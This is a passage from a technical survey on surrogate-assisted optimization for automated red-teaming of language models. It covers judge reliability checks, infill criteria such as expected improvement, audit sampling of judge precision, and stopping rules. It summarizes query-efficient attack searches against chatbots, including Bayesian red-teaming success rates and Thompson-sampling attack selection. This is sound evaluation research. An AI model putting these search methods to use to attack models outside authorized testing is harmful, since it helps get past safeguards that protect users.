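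where $\theta$ is the largest tolerable error, $n_{\max}$ is the longest run allowed on one surrogate, and the brackets mean rounding down. Err is a running average, so one unlucky generation doesn't change $\hat n$ too much. Without ties, the share of misordered pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$, so the judge in the table has an error of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5 and a maximum of 20, chosen here for illustration, the program would use that judge for 8 generations before the next real evaluation. At an error of 0.1 it would use it for 16, and at 0.5, no better than guessing, for none.

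The best number of generations to run on each surrogate varies a lot between problems. On several ten-dimensional test problems, running 5 to 15 generations made the search two to four times faster. On another, Attractive Sector, the surrogate did not help, and the best $\hat n$ was 0.

Jin and Sendhoff also adjust how often they run real evaluations, but they use the size of the surrogate's recent prediction errors instead of its ranking errors. Larger errors lead to more real evaluations in the next cycle. Even when the surrogate seems accurate, the program normally uses the true function for at least one generation per cycle, because otherwise it couldn't detect that the error had grown.

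They used this to optimize the shape of a turbine blade, where each real evaluation was a fluid-dynamics simulation. The search with the surrogate converged after about 120 generations, using fewer than 874 simulations. A search without a surrogate completed only 73 generations with about that many simulations, and ended with a similar design. The surrogate cut computing time by more than 30%, a useful reduction but modest compared with the lq-CMA-ES example.

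### Actual and predicted improvement

Jin also mentions a way of adjusting the frequency of real evaluations that comes from *trust-region* methods. In these methods, the optimizer uses the surrogate only within a limited distance of its current point. It takes the step that the surrogate rates best, evaluates the new point with the true function, and computes

$$\rho = \frac{\text{actual improvement}}{\text{improvement predicted by the surrogate}}$$

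If $\rho$ is close to 1, the optimizer keeps the step and can allow a longer one next time. If it is near 0 or negative, the optimizer makes the region smaller.

For an attack generator, the predicted improvement is the rise in the judge's score. Suppose the best attack's score rises from 0.50 to 0.90 between two checks, while its human rating rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Then $\rho$ is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25.

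This ratio can distinguish three regimes that look the same from the score alone. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, quality rose half as much as the score, so $\rho$ was 0.5. It would be about 0 if quality plateaued and negative if quality declined.

The ratio $\rho$ has two drawbacks that rank correlation doesn't. The judge and the human must use comparable scales, since a judge whose ratings are always one fifth of the human's would have a $\rho$ of 5. The ratio also depends on very few labels, and it becomes erratic when the predicted improvement in its denominator is small. A tester would do better to compare average ratings for groups of attacks from two stages of the search.

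There is also no obvious distance to limit when the candidates are prompts. The tester can instead limit the number of rounds between checks, which is closer to what s\*ACM-ES does.

Rank correlation has a different weakness. It can fall even if the judge hasn't changed, because a search's candidates become more alike as it converges. If quality and the judge's error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the expected $\tau$ is 0.5. If the standard deviation of quality then falls to 0.25 while the judge's error stays the same, the expected $\tau$ drops to 0.16. The judge still separates strong attacks from weak ones as well as before, but it ranks these similar attacks poorly, so more selection on its score will achieve little.

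### A surrogate with adjustable accuracy

Researchers can't directly set the accuracy of a real surrogate, which makes it hard to find out how accurate one needs to be. *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy* (Hanawa, Harada and Miura, 2025) instead uses a simulated surrogate with adjustable accuracy. To compare two candidates, the simulated surrogate looks up their true fitness and reverses the result with a chosen probability. An accuracy of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1.0 means every comparison is correct. The lookups don't count toward the budget.

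They tested the three strategies on six standard problems, each in 10 and 30 dimensions. Every search had a population of 40 and a budget of 2,000 real evaluations, and they ran each one 21 times. The table below lists their recommendations and the rank correlation that corresponds to each accuracy (twice the accuracy, minus 1).

| Accuracy on pairs | Equivalent $\tau$ | Recommended strategy |
|---|---|---|
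| 0.50–0.56 | 0–0.12 | Individual-based |
| 0.57–0.99 | 0.14–0.98 | Generation-based |
| 1.00 | 1 | Pre-selection |

The boundaries vary by problem. On three of the six 30-dimensional problems, generation-based control beat pre-selection even at an accuracy of 1.0. At the lower boundary, generation-based control moved ahead at an accuracy of 0.51 on one problem but not until 0.57 on another.

Generation-based control does well with a surrogate that is right only 57% of the time largely because its settings let it run for many more generations. Individual-based control used 20 real evaluations per generation, while generation-based control used one every 30 generations, so the same budget allowed 600 times as many generations. Even a slight tendency to choose better candidates adds up over that many. A coin-flip surrogate has no such tendency, and with one, generation-based control finished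 behind a search with no surrogate on five of the six 30-dimensional problems. Pre-selection with a coin-flip surrogate did about as well as no surrogate, because every candidate still had to pass a real evaluation.

A more accurate surrogate didn't always give better results. In 30 dimensions, generation-based control did best with a perfect surrogate on only one problem, although most differences above an accuracy of 0.8 weren't statistically significant. Hanawa and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's mistakes keep the population more varied. A slightly unreliable judge could do the same for a population of attacks, if its mistakes are random.

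That condition is the main obstacle to using these numbers in red-teaming. The fake surrogate errs at random, independently in each comparison, so it has no false optimum. At an accuracy of 0.57, a poor candidate has a 43% chance of beating a better one in a single comparison, but only about a 0.02% chance of winning ten in a row. A harmless response that a judge always overrates would win all ten, and a long run without real evaluations would fill the population with its descendants.

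Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that they kept surrogate accuracy constant over time and across the search space, whereas the accuracy of real surrogates varies with both. Their experiment therefore shows how well each strategy works despite noise, but it doesn't establish that a judge that ranks 57%, or even 90%, of pairs correctly is safe to use for 30 rounds.

### A failed check doesn't end the search

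The adaptive methods use different checks, but they respond to a bad result in much the same way:

| Method | Check | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| lq-CMA-ES | Rank correlation on recent points | Evaluate more of the current generation and refit |
| s\*ACM-ES | Share of new pairs in the wrong order | Refit, and use the next surrogate for fewer generations or none |
| Jin and Sendhoff's method | Size of recent prediction errors | Refit, and use the true function more often |
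| Trust region | Actual improvement divided by predicted improvement | Make the region smaller and refit |

All four reduce the use of the surrogate and continue the search. Separate rules, such as a budget or a target value, determine when the search ends. For example, the lq-CMA-ES sample run ended when it reached a target value on the true function.

For a red-teamer, dropping a judge's score and ending the search for attacks on a behavior are therefore separate decisions. A failed check is evidence about the judge but very little evidence about the target. If the tester ends the search there and records that no attack worked, a vulnerable model can look safe because its judge was poor. The search can also stop making progress while the judge passes every check, and detecting that requires a convergence test instead.

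### What refitting means for a frozen judge

An engineer refits a surrogate by adding new results to its training data. A tester can't refit a frozen judge, so they need another way to use the labels.

The simplest way to correct the proxy is to rescale its scores. If human labels show that only 20% of responses scoring 0.9 are real successes, the tester can replace 0.9 with 0.2 and adjust the other scores in the same way. This gives better thresholds and a better estimate of the ASR. But if the new scores keep the old order, $\tau$ doesn't change and a search that selects by rank keeps the same attacks, so rescaling can't remove a false optimum.

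Changing the order requires information besides the score. The tester could fit a small model that predicts the human rating from the judge's score and a few features of the response, such as its length or whether it reads like a story. The number of labels limits how many features this model can use. Jin notes that a full quadratic surrogate with $n$ inputs needs at least $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ data points. That is 66 labels for 10 inputs, which a person could provide in a day or so, but 501,501 for a 1,000-dimensional text embedding.

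The tester can also change the judge's input instead of its weights. TabPFN, the pretrained surrogate that Han and colleagues tested, takes the known data points as part of its input and predicts new ones without further training. A tester could similarly add human-graded examples to the judge's instructions, or rewrite the rubric to exclude a mistake that people have found. This takes little effort, but a rubric that fixes one mistake may introduce others, so the tester should check the revised judge on new attacks before relying on it.

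After any of these repairs, the tester should rescore the saved candidates, because it used the old score to select the current parents. This needs no new queries to the target because the responses are in the log. REPRO would also have to rescore its shared memory of accepted attacks, or it would reuse attacks that the old score wrongly accepted as starting points for other behaviors.

Refitting also uses up labels, because a label that has helped to correct the judge influences the search and can't serve as independent evidence that the corrected judge works. Loshchilov and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the surrogate's error on the newest points before adding them to its training data. A red-teamer can likewise test the judge on new labels before refitting it, and keep a separate set of labels for measuring the final ASR.

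Each repair fixes only mistakes that the search has already found, and the search may move on to another one, so the next check should use attacks generated after the repair. If the judge still can't rank them, people can grade every new attack, which is equivalent to setting $\hat n$ to 0. REPRO creates 21 candidates per round, so a person could do this for a few rounds on an important behavior, but not for the 50,000 queries in the smallest run by Lapid and colleagues.

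When refitting has failed and human grading costs too much, the tester has good reason to end the search, because no useful signal is left to guide it. If the search has produced no confirmed attack by then, the result for that behavior is unknown, and the tester shouldn't count it as a success for the target's defenses.

### When no new labels are available

Off-line optimization has the same problem from the start because it allows no real evaluations during the search, so researchers try to make the surrogate more reliable in advance. Han and colleagues list three main approaches: cleaning the existing data and looking for patterns in it, creating artificial data to fill gaps, and combining several surrogates or choosing between them.

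These methods translate poorly to judges. The 2019 overview by Jin and colleagues describes a magnesium furnace for which researchers had very few measurements, so they used a simple polynomial in place of the true objective to generate more data. Liu and colleagues similarly train their small judge on verdicts from a larger model. The extra data can make a surrogate smoother or more consistent, but it also includes any errors from the polynomial or the larger model.

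Combining judges may not help much either. When they share mistakes, as those in Schwinn and colleagues' audit did, a false optimum for one may well be a false optimum for all.

A tester with no labels can't use any of the adaptive rules, because each needs at least a few new real evaluations. The tester has to decide how many rounds to run on the judge's score before the search begins, and should report the resulting attacks as unconfirmed.

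## Which attacks should be sent for expensive checking?

A search may produce 21 new attacks per round when the tester can get only two or three gold labels. An *infill criterion* is a rule for choosing which candidates to label. The obvious rule is to take the attacks with the highest proxy scores. Han and colleagues call this exploitation and contrast it with exploration, which selects candidates where the surrogate has little data or makes uncertain predictions. A tester who only exploits can use every label on near-copies of one attack and learn nothing about the rest.

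### A surrogate with a mean and an uncertainty

Exploration needs an estimate of how far off each prediction could be. The usual tool is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a normal distribution for each candidate's quality instead of a single number. The mean $\mu$ is the best guess, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ expresses the uncertainty. The model assumes that similar candidates have similar quality. A function called the kernel measures similarity, from 1 for identical candidates to nearly 0 for very different ones. For text, the tester can compute this similarity from embeddings.

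Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, give the prediction for a new candidate $x$ as

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y} \qquad\qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the known ratings, $\mathbf{k}$ holds the similarities between $x$ and each rated candidate, and $K$ holds the similarities among the rated candidates. The formulas assume that ratings are exact and that, before any are known, each candidate's rating has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

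With one rated candidate, the formulas reduce to $\mu = ky$ and $\sigma^2 = 1 - k^2$. A tester could use them to model the human rating minus the judge's score, so that predictions start at the judge's score and change as labels arrive. Suppose a person gives 0.3 to an attack that the judge scored 0.9, a difference of −0.6. For a near-copy with a similarity of 0.9, the model lowers the judge's score by 0.54, and $\sigma$ falls to 44% of its starting value. For an attack with a similarity of 0.1, it lowers the score by only 0.06, and $\sigma$ hardly changes. One label can therefore move many similar overrated attacks down the ranking, which rescaling the judge's scores can't do.

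This works only if the kernel separates responses that should get different labels. Two responses can have almost identical embeddings even though one omits the dangerous part. After a person labels one, the model's prediction for the other will be wrong but have low uncertainty.

### Three criteria that disagree

Let $f^+$ be the best confirmed rating so far, and let $Z = (\mu - f^+)/\sigma$. Three common criteria are the *probability of improvement* (PI), the *expected improvement* (EI) and the *upper confidence bound* (UCB):

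$$\text{PI} = \Phi(Z)$$

$$\text{EI} = (\mu - f^+)\,\Phi(Z) + \sigma\,\phi(Z)$$

$$\text{UCB} = \mu + \kappa\sigma$$

$\Phi(Z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $Z$, and $\phi(Z)$ is the height of its bell curve at $Z$. PI is the chance that a candidate beats the best so far. EI is the average gain, counting a worse result as zero. UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, and the tester sets the size of that bonus with $\kappa$.

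Suppose the best confirmed rating is 0.60 and the tester can label one of three attacks. The UCB column uses $\kappa = 2$, and bold marks the choice under each criterion.

| Attack | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | PI | EI | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, much like a confirmed attack | 0.65 | 0.03 | **0.95** | 0.051 | 0.71 |
| B, a moderate variation | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.55 | **0.070** | 0.92 |
| C, unlike anything labeled | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.045 | **1.00** |

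PI chooses A because it is almost certain to be slightly better. EI chooses B, which has a lower mean than A but a better chance of a large gain. UCB chooses C, the attack with the lowest mean, because it could be excellent.

These choices also depend on the settings. With $\kappa$ below about 1.5, UCB no longer chooses C. Brochu and colleagues describe a common version of PI that counts only improvements larger than a set margin, and they quote a warning that the result is extremely sensitive to that margin. In this example, PI chooses A with no margin, B with a margin of 0.1 and C with a margin of 0.3.

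*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) calls EI the most commonly used criterion. EI needs two adjustments for red-teaming. First, human ratings are noisy. Brochu and colleagues suggest handling noise by setting $f^+$ to the highest *predicted* mean, so that one lucky rating doesn't become the score to beat. Second, if people give only yes-or-no labels, no attack can improve on the first confirmed success, so a tester who wants many different attacks needs a criterion that rewards new successes.

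An attack without a label can stay in the search. Hao and colleagues point out that if a program evaluates only one candidate per generation and builds only on evaluated candidates, its population barely changes. Their searches improved when they also used promising unevaluated candidates as parents. In red-teaming, this would let some overrated attacks produce descendants, so the tester should record which parents haven't been checked.

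### Bayesian red-teaming

*Bayesian optimization* repeatedly fits a surrogate such as a Gaussian process, chooses a candidate with an infill criterion, evaluates it, and refits the surrogate. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used it to find messages that drew offensive replies from a chatbot, starting from large pools of ready-made messages. Their Gaussian process used each message's embedding to predict the score, from −1 to 1, that a classifier would give the reply. Scores above 0 counted as offensive.

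They chose messages by expected improvement (EI), with a penalty for messages that resembled the successes already found. They also capped earlier scores at 0 when computing the reference value, so the search looked for more successes instead of a higher score. Fitting time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so they fitted the model to at most 1,000 past results and chose messages in batches of 10.

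With 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, an early open-weight chatbot, and a pool of 1 million messages, random choice succeeded 0.8% of the time (roughly 160 successes) and the Bayesian search succeeded 10.3% of the time (roughly 2,060). A version of the search that also edited the messages reached 39.1%. With 5,000 queries to each of two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, the basic search raised the success rate from 35.5% to 76.3% on one and from 10.7% to 40.4% on the other.

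The surrogate's inputs mattered as much as the selection rule. On another pool, the basic search reached 11.4%, while choosing the messages that were themselves most offensive reached 41.5%. When Lee and colleagues added each message's offensiveness score to the Gaussian process's inputs, the search reached 52.5%.

In this work, the expensive step was querying the target, and a classifier's score decided which attacks counted as successes. The Gaussian process was therefore a surrogate for a proxy score. More evaluations made it better at predicting the classifier's scores, including the mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their successes may be false. For future work, they suggest searching with a limited number of human scores, alone or combined with the classifier's.

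### Newer systems still predict the judge

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a small neural network that predicts a mean and a variance for the evaluator's verdict on each candidate. The program then uses *Thompson sampling*. It draws one random value from each of 500 candidates' predicted distributions and takes the candidate with the highest draw, so uncertain candidates are sometimes chosen. The experiments ran 10,000 trials per target and used the classifier Llama-Guard-2 both to train the network and to decide which attacks had succeeded.

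Other systems apply these rules to whole categories of attack. *RedTWIZ* (2025) tests Thompson sampling and an upper confidence bound for choosing a strategy, and *AMT-X* (2026) ranks techniques by their observed success rate plus a bonus that shrinks with use. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead fit a distribution to the target's chance of failing on a single attempt and use it to predict the attack success rate after many more attempts.

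*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) trains a linear probe on the target's internal activations to predict how highly a judge will score the conversation later. On a 27-billion-parameter target, ranking branches of a conversation with the probe gave an average peak score of 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.76 when Claude Opus 4.8 ranked them and 0.72 when they were chosen at random. The probe takes little compute, but it gives only a point estimate, so a tester can't use it for EI or UCB without adding a measure of uncertainty. The peak score is also the highest of up to 96 judge scores per audit, which favors replies that the judge overrates.

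### Estimating a judge's uncertainty

A judge usually returns a score with no $\sigma$ attached, so the tester has to estimate one. Calling the judge several times on the same response shows how much its verdict varies. Jao and Lampinen take the median of three calls when Opus ranks branches, and the spread of those calls would give a rough $\sigma$ at no extra cost. Disagreement among different judges is another measure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's own confidence, derived from the probabilities behind its verdict. (Repeating the attack itself, as Freenor and colleagues do, measures variation in the target's responses, which is a separate source of uncertainty.)

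All three estimates measure variation in verdicts, so they can't detect a consistent mistake. If every judge gives a harmless response 0.55 every time, $\sigma$ is 0. If the best confirmed rating is 0.60, the response's EI is also 0, so nobody checks it.

Schwinn and colleagues' audit found that judges share errors, so checking only the attacks they disagree about can miss many false successes. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 attacks, of which 350 are real successes. Two other judges also accept 700 of them, including 200 real ones, and disagree about the remaining 300, including 150 real ones. A tester who labels only the disputed attacks finds 150 false successes and misses the 500 that all three judges accepted.

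A Gaussian process fitted to human labels has an advantage because its $\sigma$ depends on how far an attack is from labeled ones, not on how confident the judges are. It can still miss an error that looks like a labeled success, and only random selection gives every confident mistake a chance of being checked.

### Sampling for search and sampling for audit

EI assumes that the main benefit of an evaluation is a better result at the point evaluated. In an audit, however, the tester labels some attacks to estimate how often the judge is wrong about the rest. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) draws the same distinction between active learning, which chooses examples to label in order to build a good model, and active evaluation, which chooses them in order to measure one.

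Here are the same 1,000 accepted attacks, divided by the judge's score:

| Judge's score | Accepted attacks | Real successes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |

If the tester labels 60 of the 100 top-scored attacks, about 48 will be real, so the estimated precision will be about 80%, but the overall precision is 35%. Labeling all 100 gives exactly 80%, so a larger sample from the top doesn't help. The estimate can also be too low. If the search had exploited the judge and only 10 of the top 100 were real, overall precision would be 28%, but the estimate from the top 100 would be 10%.

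*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that follow from a set of labels alone, without any assumption about the unlabeled items. If a tester labels the top 100 of 1,000 attacks and finds 80 real successes, precision across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, because the other 900 are unlabeled.

A random sample of 60 from all 1,000 contains 21 real successes on average, the correct 35%, with a typical error of about 6 percentage points. The tester can also sample unevenly and correct for it. Twenty labels from each score band would find about 16, 10 and 4 real successes. The raw share is 50%, which is still wrong. But each label in the top band stands for 5 attacks, each in the middle band for 15, and each in the bottom band for 30:

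$$16 \times 5 + 10 \times 15 + 4 \times 30 = 350$$

Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability removes the bias, though *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that the weights add variance. Sampling each band in proportion to its size avoids much of this variance. In this example, the typical error is 5.6 points with proportional sampling and 6.4 with 20 labels per band. The difference was larger when Choi and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy on exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points with proportional sampling and 4.56 with equal numbers per group. The model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, but this didn't bias the estimate because they used it only to form the groups.

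### Why infill labels make a poor audit

It is tempting to reuse the labels from the search and weight them afterwards. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, work out the right weights for labels that a program chooses one at a time from a fixed pool of $N$ items. The $m$th of $M$ labels gets the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

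where $q_m$ is the probability with which the program chose that item. If every choice is uniformly random, all weights are 1. The correction works only if every unlabeled item had some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the highest EI gives all the others no chance, and no weighting can repair that.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and following the usual rule otherwise. This makes the estimate unbiased, but the infill labels contribute almost nothing to it. With 1,000 accepted attacks, 60 labels and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, about six labels come from random choices. Each of these typically gets a weight of 9.5 to 10, while an infill label gets 0.06 or less. A tester who wants a useful estimate of precision therefore needs a separate random sample.

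### What rejected attacks can hide

Precision is calculated only from accepted attacks, and Alotaibi and Ahmed re-scored only accepted attacks, so neither measures how many successes a judge missed. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 of 20,000 candidate attacks, and 350 of the accepted attacks and 2% of the 19,000 rejected ones are real. The judge has then missed 380 successes, more than it found.

Labels on both sides allow the tester to correct the success rate. The judge accepts 5% of all candidates, including 48% of the real successes and 3.4% of the failures. The method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the formula for expected ASR for the true rate:

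$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}$$

where $t$ and $f$ are the judge's acceptance rates for real successes and for failures. This gives 3.65%, or 730 of the 20,000. But if the tester had measured $f$ on ordinary responses and got 1%, the formula would give 8.5%, more than twice the truth. The labels have to come from the search itself, because the search changes which mistakes the judge makes.

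Choosing which rejected attacks to label also involves a trade-off between search and audit. Suppose 1,000 of the rejected attacks are near misses, with scores just below the threshold, and 20% of these are real successes, compared with 1% of the other 18,000. Labeling 60 rejected attacks at random would find about one missed success. Using 40 of those 60 labels on near misses would find about eight, which is far better for the search. But the typical error in the estimated number of missed successes would rise from about 340 to 405, because each label among the other 18,000 would have to represent 900 attacks.

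### A mixed allocation and its cost

A tester with 200 labels for this search could divide them like this:

| Labels | Drawn from | Selection | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | New attacks in each round | Highest EI | Find better attacks and refit the proxy score |
| 60 | Accepted attacks | Random, in proportion to each score band | Estimate judge precision |
| 60 | Rejected attacks | Random | Estimate how many successes the judge missed |

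If each label takes three minutes, which is only a guess, this takes 10 hours, including 6 for the audit. The larger drawback is that the 120 audit labels don't go to the most promising attacks. The tester can recover some of this loss by using the audit labels to refit the proxy score after recording the estimates.

The audit would put precision within about 11 points of the truth 95% of the time. It would say much less about missed successes, where the typical error of 340 is nearly as large as the true number, 380. A tester who mainly wants the overall success rate should therefore move labels from accepted to rejected attacks. With 20 and 100 instead of 60 and 60, the typical error in the total number of real successes falls from about 350 to 280. (A later section covers how many labels a stopping decision needs.)

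A tester who needs only one confirmed flaw to fix and won't report an attack success rate (ASR) can skip the audit and use all 200 labels for infill.

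## Can convergence tests tell a search when to stop?

A convergence test ends a search once further progress looks unlikely, even if the judge passes every check. REPRO's rule for restarting a stalled search is a crude example. Researchers in evolutionary computation and Bayesian optimization have built more careful tests, some with mathematical guarantees. Most of these tests measure progress by the score the search optimizes, so when that score is a proxy, they detect only when the proxy score stops improving.

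### Tests on a history of scores

*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) recommends a stagnation test for CMA-ES. The program records the best and the median fitness in each generation. Within roughly the last 20% of the run, it compares the median of the latest 30% of values in each record with the median of the earliest 30%, using medians so that one lucky generation doesn't decide the result. The search stops if neither record has improved.

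The test needs a history of at least $120 + 30n/\lambda$ generations for a problem with $n$ variables and $\lambda$ candidates per generation. With ten variables and ten candidates, that is 150 generations. The genetic algorithm of Lapid and colleagues ends after 100 generations and Red-TTT after 15 rounds, so neither runs long enough to use the test. A red-teamer would have to shorten the history, which makes the test more sensitive to noise.

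Hansen also stops the search if the best value has not changed at all for a set number of generations, and recommends reconsidering the objective function when many candidates share one fitness value. That is good advice for a tester whose judge has started giving every attack the maximum score.

### Tests from multi-objective search

In multi-objective search, each candidate has several scores. For example, a red-teamer might want attacks that score highly with the judge and also differ from those already found. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Researchers often measure a population's progress by its *hypervolume*, the size of the region of possible scores that its members dominate, bounded below by a fixed reference point.

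In *Benchmarking Stopping Criteria for Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, Kitamura and Tanabe (2026) compare four published tests of this kind. *Online convergence detection* (OCD) calculates the hypervolume and similar measures over a recent window of generations. It stops the search when their variance is below a limit, or when a regression line through them has no statistically significant slope.

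The slope condition is risky because a slope can fail to reach significance for lack of data. If a score rises by 0.005 per generation, with random variation of 0.05 around the trend, the standard error of the slope over 10 generations is 0.0055. The test would usually find no significant slope and stop a search that was on course to gain 0.5 over the next 100 generations. Over 20 generations, the standard error falls to 0.0019 and the test would usually detect the rise.

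*MGBM*, which takes its name from its authors' initials, compares each population with the one before. Its mutual domination rate is

$$\text{MDR} = \frac{\text{old members that a new one dominates}}{\text{size of old population}} - \frac{\text{new members that an old one dominates}}{\text{size of new population}}$$

If new members dominate 8 of 20 old ones, and old members dominate 2 of 20 new ones, the rate is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The rate is noisy, so MGBM passes it through a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way toward each new measurement. The search stops when the estimate falls below a threshold.

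The *entropy criterion* divides the space of scores into a grid and records what share of the population is in each cell. It measures how much this distribution differs between consecutive generations and stops the search once that difference has stayed the same for a set number of generations.

*Epsilon-progress* also uses a grid, with cells of side $\epsilon$. A new candidate counts as progress only if it lands in an unoccupied cell and no saved candidate dominates it. With a single score and $\epsilon$ at 0.05, a rise from 0.81 to 0.84 doesn't count, but a rise from 0.84 to 0.86 does. The search stops after a set number of generations without progress.

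### Which test stops at the right time?

Saving evaluations and finding good solutions pull in opposite directions, so a comparison of stopping rules often has no clear winner. Kitamura and Tanabe combine the two in a measure called POSE. They define the ideal stopping point $FE^*$ as the number of evaluations at which the best hypervolume so far last improved by more than $\delta$ in one generation. For a rule that stops after $FE^{\text{stop}}$ evaluations, out of a maximum of $FE^{\max}$,

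$$\text{POSE} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{FE^{\text{stop}} - FE^*}{FE^{\max}} & \text{if } FE^{\text{stop}} \ge FE^* \\[2ex] \alpha\,\dfrac{FE^* - FE^{\text{stop}}}{FE^{\max}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Lower scores are better, and $\alpha$ is a penalty for stopping early, usually 2. If the ideal stopping point in a run of 100,000 evaluations is 60,000, stopping at 70,000 scores 0.1 and stopping at 50,000 scores 0.2.

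The researchers ran five algorithms on eight test problems, saved every population's scores, and replayed them to each stopping rule. This let them compare the rules on the same runs without repeating the search for each one. Replaying works because a stopping rule uses only the populations up to that point and doesn't affect the search until it ends it. They included a simple baseline that stops when the best hypervolume hasn't improved for a set number of generations.

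The table gives each rule's average rank across the eight problems, where 1 is best. These results are for two objectives and NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm.

| Rule | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.0001$ | $\delta = 0.001$ | $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy criterion | **1.62** | 2.38 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| MGBM | 1.88 | 3.25 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| No new best (baseline) | 2.88 | **1.88** | 2.38 | 2.75 |
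| Epsilon-progress | 3.62 | 2.88 | **1.88** | 2.25 |
| OCD | 5.00 | 4.62 | 2.12 | **1.38** |

A different test ranks first in each column. OCD stops early, so it ranks last when every tiny gain counts and first when only large gains do. Raising the penalty $\alpha$ above 2 made little difference. The ranking also changed with the search algorithm and the number of objectives.

Kitamura and Tanabe mostly used default settings and say that a rigorous comparison has yet to be done. MGBM never stopped at its default threshold of 0.0001, so they raised it to 0.12. The results are therefore weak evidence for any particular rule, but they do show that before choosing a rule, a tester has to decide how small an improvement justifies more searching. Even then, $\delta$ applies to a single generation, so a run that gained 0.0009 per generation for 500 generations would count as having made no progress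 at $\delta = 0.001$.

### Stopping rules in Bayesian optimization

The tests described so far measure recent progress. Bayesian optimization uses a surrogate model to predict the values of untried candidates, so its stopping rules can estimate how much improvement remains. A candidate's *regret* is the gap between its value and the best possible value.

A simple rule is to stop when no candidate has an expected improvement above a threshold. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses this rule to end simulated searches. It proves that a candidate's expected improvement is at most the current regret plus terms for the surrogate's error and uncertainty. If the surrogate is accurate, a large expected improvement therefore means that better candidates remain. But a small expected improvement doesn't show that the search is finished, because an overconfident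 surrogate can predict almost no improvement anywhere while the regret is still large.

The threshold is also hard to choose. In *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that published thresholds for expected improvement stopped many of their searches too soon, so they tried values from $10^{-9}$ down to $10^{-17}$ instead.

Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, lets the user choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a risk $\delta$ instead. The search stops when it has a candidate $x$ for which

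$$\Pr\big(f^* - f(x) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $f^*$ is the best possible value. To estimate this probability, the program draws random functions from the Gaussian process, each a version of the true function that fits the data so far. It finds the highest point of each one and counts how often $x$ comes within $\epsilon$ of it. The estimate can be off because the number of draws is limited, so Wilson sets aside half of the risk for that error. At a total risk of 5%, the candidate must pass in 97.5% of draws.

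The guarantee holds "under the model", so it depends on the Gaussian process having the right settings. With the correct settings, 96% to 100% of runs ended with a solution within the tolerance. When the program had to estimate the settings from data, the success rate was 88% or 92% on comparable four-dimensional problems, depending on the noise, and 64% on a standard six-dimensional test function. In a third of the six-dimensional runs, the estimated settings implied a smoother function than the real one, and the search settled on a local optimum. Wilson recommends more cautious model settings and a large fixed budget as a backup.

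Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, avoid the random draws. Their rule is for searches that always pick the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound, $\mu + \kappa\sigma$. If every true value is within $\kappa\sigma$ of its prediction, the best possible value can't exceed the chosen candidate's upper bound, and the candidate's own value can't be below $\mu - \kappa\sigma$. Its regret is therefore at most

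$$(\mu + \kappa\sigma) - (\mu - \kappa\sigma) = 2\kappa\sigma$$

plus a small term for continuous search spaces. Wang and colleagues tighten this known bound by about 30% and stop when it falls below $\epsilon$.

The guarantee requires a very large $\kappa$. In one four-dimensional example, $\kappa$ is about 13 after 500 evaluations. Even if $\sigma$ has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, the tightened bound is still 1.80 times that value, far too wide to show that a search is nearly finished. In two six-dimensional tests with the correct settings, every run succeeded, but runs under the rule used on average 483 and 510 of the 512 allowed evaluations, even though they had found a good enough candidate after about 10 and 12.

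With estimated settings, the success rate on such problems fell to 72% and 60%, against a target of 95%. Wilson's rule had success rates of 20% and 18% in the same tests. Across all 14 problems, the new rule averaged 84% and Wilson's about 71%, so the new rule is more reliable but falls short of its target when its assumptions don't hold.

| Rule | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the surrogate |
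|---|---|---|
| Small expected improvement | Nothing about the remaining regret | Useful only if predictions and uncertainties are accurate |
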